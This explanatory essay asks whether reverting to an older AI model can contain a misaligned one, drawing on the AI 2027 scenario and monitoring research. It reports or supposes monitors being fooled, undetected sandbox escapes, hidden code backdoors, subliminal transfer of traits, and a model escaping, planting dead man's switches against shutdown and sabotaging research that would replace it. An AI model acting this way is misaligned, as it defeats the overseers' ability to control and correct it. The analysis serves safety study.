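AI monitors can also draw the wrong conclusion from what they read. In a security simulation run by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. Exame reports that the reviewing model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not explained the difference or given the number of records, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But Anthropic's trial monitor made the same kind of mistake when it accepted Mythos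 5's argument that nothing around it was real. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. Safer-1's reasoning would be OpenBrain's main clue if the model were plotting but had not yet done anything suspicious.

In other experiments, reading the chain of thought helped monitors find problems they had missed when they saw only the actions. A developer could run two monitors, one that sees only the actions and one that also sees the reasoning, and investigate whenever either raises an alarm. In the AISI simulation, this arrangement would have missed at most 19% of violations, though it would also produce more false alarms. Choosing monitors from different developers would help, since AISI warns that models from the same family may share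 blind spots.

Watching actions alone is becoming less reliable too. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version AISI tested lacked its usual safeguards but still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. An older model's weakness is therefore an advantage, because a monitor is more likely to catch it even if its reasoning reveals nothing.

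### What going back restores

OpenAI's study suggests that a model can become harder to read in two ways, and that undoing each would mean returning to a different point in its development. A model's ability to reason without writing out the steps comes largely from better pretraining and from architecture. Retraining the newest model from its own pretrained version would leave most of that ability in place, so the developer would need an older pretrained model. A model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning can come from later stages of training. Returning to a version saved before those stages and training it differently might be enough to undo that.

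OpenBrain builds Safer-1 on Agent-2's pretraining and removes the neuralese. But it keeps most of Agent-4's training environment, so Safer-1 could easily learn whatever Agent-4 learned there about presenting its thoughts.

Older models are more transparent, but with each new generation, the previous one or two models become worse fallbacks. A company that withdrew GPT-6 Astra could go back one step to Sol, which scored 16.1%. If it withdrew GPT-6.2 Astra, one step back would be GPT-6 Astra, which scored 60.9%. Google DeepMind has likewise acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors.

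In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change, and warned that it would erode without effective intervention. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening "faster than we anticipated". AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. A developer that wants the option of reverting should therefore choose a readable model now and keep it in working order, along with its pretrained version, instead of relying on whichever model is second newest when it finds misalignment.

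A company may also be able to make its current model more readable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. If two answers seem equally likely to someone who has seen only the question, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning then lets the reader predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits.

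The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The method doesn't reward the model based on a monitor's verdicts, so it avoids directly teaching the model to fool that monitor. It might work less well on a model that schemes, because a chain of thought can predict an answer perfectly and still leave out the real reason for it, as a false but convincing justification would.

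Developers could also use a smaller model with a long chain of thought. Earlier OpenAI research found that such a model can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little, according to Инк. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computing power to run, which is unattractive for a company serving millions of customers. It would suit OpenBrain much better, because withdrawing Agent-4 frees the chips that were running it.

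### How far back to go

Going back one model may be enough, as it was when returning from Astra to Sol avoided the fault in Astra's safety work. In AISI's test of attacks on outsiders, however, going back one model cut the rate from 29.2% to 6.3%, and it reached zero only after going back two. A developer therefore can't assume that a fault began with the model where it was first noticed.

OpenBrain's Agent-3 is dishonest to make itself look good, and in Agent-4 this dishonesty develops into plotting. Restarting Agent-3 would remove the plotting but keep the dishonesty. To avoid both, OpenBrain would have to return to Agent-2, which sometimes flatters people but is mostly aligned.

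Agent-2 may be too weak for the work, though. OpenBrain needs about three months to get from Safer-1 to Safer-2. At Safer-1's speed, that equals 60 months of research without AI, which would take Agent-2 20 months because it only triples the pace. The comparison is rough, since the multiplier describes algorithmic research rather than safety work, but DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain. *AI 2027* adds that large organisations made up of Agent-2 copies are not very effective.

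Agent-3 is fast enough, but Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that it is worse at alignment research than at making models more capable, because it has had far less practice at alignment and because good alignment work is harder to reward. It has also absorbed OpenBrain's optimism about safety. If OpenBrain judged Agent-3 by its general ability, it would therefore overestimate how well Agent-3 could repair the next model.

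A model's age is a poor guide to what it has inherited, because developers reuse training data, tasks and graders across generations. With Safer-1, for example, OpenBrain goes back two generations in pretraining but hardly at all in the later training environment. If a company can trace a fault to one ingredient, it can remove that ingredient and keep the rest. OpenAI may have come close to this with Astra, whose performance gap disappeared when researchers subtracted the effect of a single training dataset. A company that can't trace the fault has to guess how far back to go.

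A developer could also give older models different jobs. A model too weak to repair its successor may still be good enough to read its reasoning, and in the slowdown ending weaker models help to catch Agent-4's lies on Slack. But this works only while the gap in ability is small and the newer model has no control over the older one's work. Later in the same ending, American diplomats tell China that its model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned. Chinese officials have older models build and run tests, which DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suspect that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, and ask how long it has been in charge of security at China's data centres.

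## What danger remains after the reversion

A company that finds the misalignment in time, shuts down its newest model and restarts an older one that is both safe and useful still faces some risk. Other people may hold copies of the withdrawn model. The company's software and research files contain work the withdrawn model did, and later models may have learned from its output. A rival's misaligned model may still be running. The company will also eventually want to build something more powerful again.

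### Copies outside the company

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* mentions no copy of Agent-4 outside OpenBrain, but its escape is central to the plot of the AI Futures Project's later scenario. Max Harms, who wrote MIRI's response to *AI 2027* in his own name, thinks an escape is more likely. He points out that Agent-4 will have read *AI 2027*, so it will know that a committee might shut it down. He expects it to take control of the computers it runs on, leave the data centre and set up dead man's switches that would trigger if anyone shut it down.

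A dead man's switch would make shutting down the model dangerous. Staff who suspected one would have to look for it while the model was still running and could notice the search.

An escaped copy would probably survive. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds that even Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. But an escaped copy would be short of computing power. In a passage about enforcing treaties, *AI 2027* estimates that a hidden cluster with 5% of the original computing power could do AI research about 5% as fast. By that rule, an Agent-4 with 5% of its former chips would have a progress multiplier of 3.5, far behind Safer-1's 20.

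An escaped copy is unlikely to beat its developer at research unless a country with plenty of chips hosts it. The more immediate danger is harm that needs little computing power, such as cyberattacks or help with a biological weapon.

OpenBrain's own backups are a smaller risk. Its investigators need old versions of Agent-4 to question, but each one gives thieves another copy to steal. Encrypting the backups, as OpenAI did with its research prototype in July 2026, is a reasonable compromise between keeping and deleting them.

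### The code and research it leaves behind

Agent-4 wrote much of OpenBrain's code and ran its cybersecurity. In the slowdown ending, researchers re-examine its interpretability work, but the story does not show anyone checking the rest of the company's software for backdoors. By December OpenBrain has security meant to keep out hostile governments, but this offers little reassurance if Agent-4 designed part of it. The tabletop exercises do not address this risk either, since no AI player in the AI Futures Project's early games planted a backdoor.

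*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental evidence on how hard such a search would be. One language model inserted a flaw into a short program, which still had to pass its usual tests but give a wrong answer to an input the model had chosen. A second model then inspected the code. Even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest inspectors. More capable attackers did better because more of their flaws worked, not because the flaws were harder to spot.

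This is encouraging, but many of the flaws would have been obvious to a person. A real attack could spread across many files that each look harmless.

The company also has to find every flaw. If Agent-4 left 20 backdoors and a search had an independent 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Going back to software saved before the model had access to it may be safer, but the company would lose everything useful the model had added.

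Misleading research records are harder to correct than backdoors, which testers can at least look for. *AI 2027* says that Agent-4 also does poor work on capabilities research that would lead to its own replacement. OpenBrain's records could therefore list good ideas as failures, and Safer-1's designers would have no obvious reason to try them again. GPT-6 Astra's reports of obstacles that did not exist are a mild example of the same problem.

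### Models that learned from its output

OpenBrain routinely trains its models on text that other models wrote. Agent-2, for instance, gets new weights every day after training on data from the previous day's version. If OpenBrain keeps updating Agent-3 in the same way, the version it restarts might have learned from Agent-4, unless that version was saved before Agent-4 existed.

Removing any suspicious text from the training data may not be a sufficient precaution. In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model (the teacher) passes a trait to another (the student) through data unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example in which researchers tell the teacher that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then train the student on those numbers, and it sometimes says cats when asked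 for its favourite animal.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity, and pushing the activity in that direction brings out a trait. The push that makes the teacher favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student built on the same model can predict those numbers better by developing a similar push, so it comes to favour cats too. In a different model, the same push affects the numbers less, so the student has less to pick up.

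Models can pass on more harmful traits than a fondness for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained students on 100,000 number sequences from a teacher that tended to cheat. The teacher played chess against a program it could beat only by hacking the game, and it tried to hack every time. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from teachers without this tendency.

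The same researchers also transferred a conditional habit from one model to another. The teacher model had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number sequences, the student model answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's. A developer would fear something similar from Agent-4, which behaves well until the circumstances suit misbehavior.

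The chess students saw the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely choices at each step, not just the numbers it wrote, which gave them unusually rich data to learn from. Dubiński and colleagues warn that the amount of transfer depends heavily on such details. They used cheating and French as stand-ins for scheming, which is hard to produce and measure reliably, so their experiments do not show that scheming would pass between models in this way.

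*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tests a closer case, using teachers that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The misalignment spread even in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher only guides its choice of words. Filtering did not prevent this. If a misaligned model guided its replacement this way, staff could read all the training text and find nothing that the misaligned model had written.

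A different starting model gives some protection. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured the difference in small models that learned from number sequences. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in the comparison group did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different initial weights and a different order of pretraining data, only 19% did, typically by less than one point.

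In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained two larger models on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in a few percent. But the paper cites evidence that traits pass between different models more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. Developers train mostly on language, so switching to a different starting model may protect them less than the number experiments suggest.

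Tang and colleagues observed transfer even when they adjusted all of a model's weights, so full-scale training is not necessarily safe. Some researchers have linked the effect to LoRA, a method that uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on to the weights.

These findings give OpenBrain a reason to keep Agent-4's output away from Agent-3 in particular, because Agent-4 began as a copy of Agent-3 and traits should pass between them relatively easily. Safer-1 uses Agent-2's pretraining and is probably better protected, though how much better depends on how closely Agent-4's pretraining resembles Agent-2's.

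### A rival's model that nobody withdrew

*AI 2027* explores this danger most fully. OpenBrain's changes to its own models do not remove the misaligned DeepCent-2, and the story ends well for humanity only because the two sides' AIs make a deal.

Harms doubts that OpenBrain would keep up and expects rivals to overtake any country that goes back to an older model. He thinks that if the United States and China both paused, opponents of the pause would take models to other countries and start new projects there. He concludes that only a worldwide moratorium would be likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to arrange.

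He also objects that *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain too big a lead, since the top American developers are close together and learn from each other. In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's response, one of the scenario's writers partly agreed. Over the previous six months, the writer had come to see the race as closer, but still thought it reasonable to expect one company to regain a lead of a couple of months.

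In a closer race, reverting to an older model puts a developer at a greater disadvantage, but the evidence that prompted the reversion is also more useful. Companies that use similar training methods are likely to produce models with similar faults, so a developer that catches its own model scheming has also learned something about its rivals' models. Sharing that evidence with them could reduce the danger more than the reversion itself.

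A warning is not enough if the rival, like DeepCent, is too afraid of falling behind to act on it. *AI 2040* tries to remove that fear. According to Astral Codex Ten, besides the inspections of data centres, the plan has the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips. If both governments agreed that a model was dangerous, they could then stop it almost everywhere.

### The climb back to superintelligence

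OpenBrain does not stay with Safer-1 for long. According to the scenario's explanatory box, reproduced in *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, Safer-3 has a more advanced architecture "similar to the old Agent-4". Within four months of shutting down Agent-4, OpenBrain has therefore built another model that people cannot read. This time, Safer-2, which is aligned, can read Safer-3's thoughts. Safer-3 is then supposed to oversee its own successor, and so on "ad infinitum".

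Using weaker AIs to supervise stronger ones is called scalable oversight. Engels and colleagues estimated how often a chain like OpenBrain's would work. They had language models play four games in which one model, the Houdini, tries to get past another, the Guard. Each model received two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for each role. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

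1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The Guard wins half the time if the two ratings are equal and about 9% of the time if it is 400 points behind.

The researchers then worked out how ratings in each game rose with general ability, measured by the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking. From these trends, they estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, with the best number of intermediate steps.

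| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer in a group through discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right half the time in Debate, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens.

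These rates depend on strong assumptions. The calculation extends straight-line trends, treats the steps as independent, and assumes that success requires every step to work. The researchers also told the models to deceive, and a model with its own hidden aims may behave differently.

Most importantly for OpenBrain, the rates assume that the stronger model is trying to win. If Safer-3 has the goals OpenBrain intended, it won't be trying to beat Safer-2. The rates are therefore closer to the chance that Safer-2 catches Safer-3 if training fails than to the chance that the whole plan works. Safer-2 can also read Safer-3's thoughts, an advantage that the Guards did not have.

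A chain can fail even if each step is fairly safe. OpenBrain makes three handovers between Safer-1 and Safer-4, and if each had a 90% chance of going well, all three would succeed 73% of the time. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how long people would keep control if they repeated the process. With a 5% chance of permanent failure each time, the chance that they are still in control halves about every 13 or 14 rounds. A chain that continues indefinitely is safe only if the risk shrinks quickly from one model to the next.

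The last handover in the story is the hardest to check. By then, almost half a million AI researchers are working at 40 times human speed. Because AIs wrote most of the tests and safety case, a secretly misaligned Safer-3 could have helped write the evidence that cleared Safer-4. Tests written by people or by a model with a separate history would give OpenBrain some evidence free of Safer-3's influence.

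Harms approves of removing neuralese and of not rewarding Safer-1 for nice-looking thoughts, but he finds another weakness at an earlier step. OpenBrain tries many training methods and keeps one that produces a model whose thoughts look right. He calls this an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", training a model against the signal that is supposed to reveal its faults.

Suppose 5% of the methods produce an aligned model, and 10% of the rest produce a misaligned model whose thoughts look fine. If OpenBrain adopts the first method that produces a model whose thoughts look fine, the chance that the model is aligned is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%. A second, independent test that also passes 10% of misaligned models would raise that chance to 84%, provided OpenBrain had not used the test to choose the method.

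The LessWrong post raises a different doubt about OpenBrain's plan, whether a model that reasons in words could ever be good enough at research to carry it out. Its author thought this unlikely in late 2025, when progress on some benchmarks seemed to be slowing. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled weakens the argument.

### An exercise in hope

Harms objects more broadly that the slowdown ending needs too many things to go right. He doubts that the American and Chinese leaders would take misalignment so seriously. He thinks they would treat it like a problem with human staff and ask for better oversight, not for a fundamentally different kind of mind. He also thinks the story exaggerates how well people cooperate, and he finds the calm American election implausible. He calls the ending "an exercise in hope" and says such exercises are good as long as their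 writers label them clearly.

Some of these objections matter more to a reversion than others. A model that prepares for its own shutdown could defeat the reversion directly, while a bitter election might ruin the rest of the story without bringing Agent-4 back.

Harms acknowledges that the writers did not mean the ending to be realistic, and *AI 2027* presents it only as a more hopeful way events could go. He suspects he finds it even less realistic than they do, so their disagreement is mostly about how unrealistic it is.

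### What a reversion can still repair

Whether a reversion can still help depends on how much harm the model has done and how hard it is to stop. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) calls these measures severity and persistence, and uses them to distinguish three outcomes. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

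Reverting to an older model works best when the misalignment is a deviation. Astra's poor safety work is probably an example, and one researcher solved the immediate problem by switching to another model.

In bounded loss of control, a reversion can only be part of the response. If copies of Agent-4 were running in a dozen countries, shutting down the original would not stop them. It would at least prevent the original from helping them, and a trustworthy older model could help find the copies and repair the damage. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises face this kind of situation without such a model ready.

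A reversion is useless after a strict loss of control, because nobody is left to carry it out or no one can regain control. This happens in the race ending of *AI 2027*. The slowdown ending is harder to classify, because the loss is permanent but far less severe than extinction. A misaligned AI receives part of space, while people on Earth live well.

Stix and colleagues also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access, resources and ability to cause a loss of control if something triggers it, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. A company that withdraws Agent-4 but gives Agent-3 the same access is still vulnerable, even though it has removed one possible trigger. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task. A reversion is a good time to do this because staff have to set up the older model's access again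 anyway.

### Putting the five conditions together

A reversion has to meet all five conditions to end the danger. The table gives an invented probability of meeting each condition, assuming that the newest model is working against its developer and that the earlier conditions have been met. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a more capable model.

| Condition | Chance | Chance of getting this far | Chance with a more capable model | Chance of getting this far |
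|---|---|---|---|---|
| People find and believe the misalignment in time | 0.8 | 80% | 0.6 | 60% |
| The people in charge decide to step back | 0.7 | 56% | 0.5 | 30% |
| The model does not prevent its withdrawal | 0.7 | 39% | 0.4 | 12% |
| The older model is safe and useful enough | 0.8 | 31% | 0.7 | 8% |
| People manage the residual risk | 0.7 | 22% | 0.5 | 4% |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what would really happen. Five fairly good chances can combine into a poor one (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.22). Improving a single condition helps only a little. Raising the last chance from 0.7 to 0.9 would bring the total to 0.28, while raising all five to 0.9 would bring it to 0.59.

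Each chance has to be estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold, because the conditions are connected. A company careful enough to discover the misalignment is probably also more willing to act on it, so the chance that it acts should be higher than for an average company. Multiplying figures for average companies would make the total too low.

Reverting successfully tends to get harder in every respect as models become more capable. A more capable model can hide its aims better, is more valuable to keep, and has more ways to resist. It is also further ahead of the older model, and any copies or backdoors it leaves are more dangerous. In the example, moderate drops in all five chances cut the overall chance from 22% to 4%. A company therefore has a much better chance if it reverts at the first model that gives it good reason to, instead of waiting for a clearer case with a stronger model.

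The other 78% of cases do not all end in catastrophe. In about 9% of all cases, the company meets the first four conditions but not the last, so the misaligned model is out of service but some danger remains. The reversion still gives people more time. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 by November 2027 if it stays in use, whereas OpenBrain does not reach superintelligence until April 2028 if it reverts. Even if Safer-4 had turned out to be misaligned, people would have had about five more months to warn other developers, search for stolen copies and negotiate with China.
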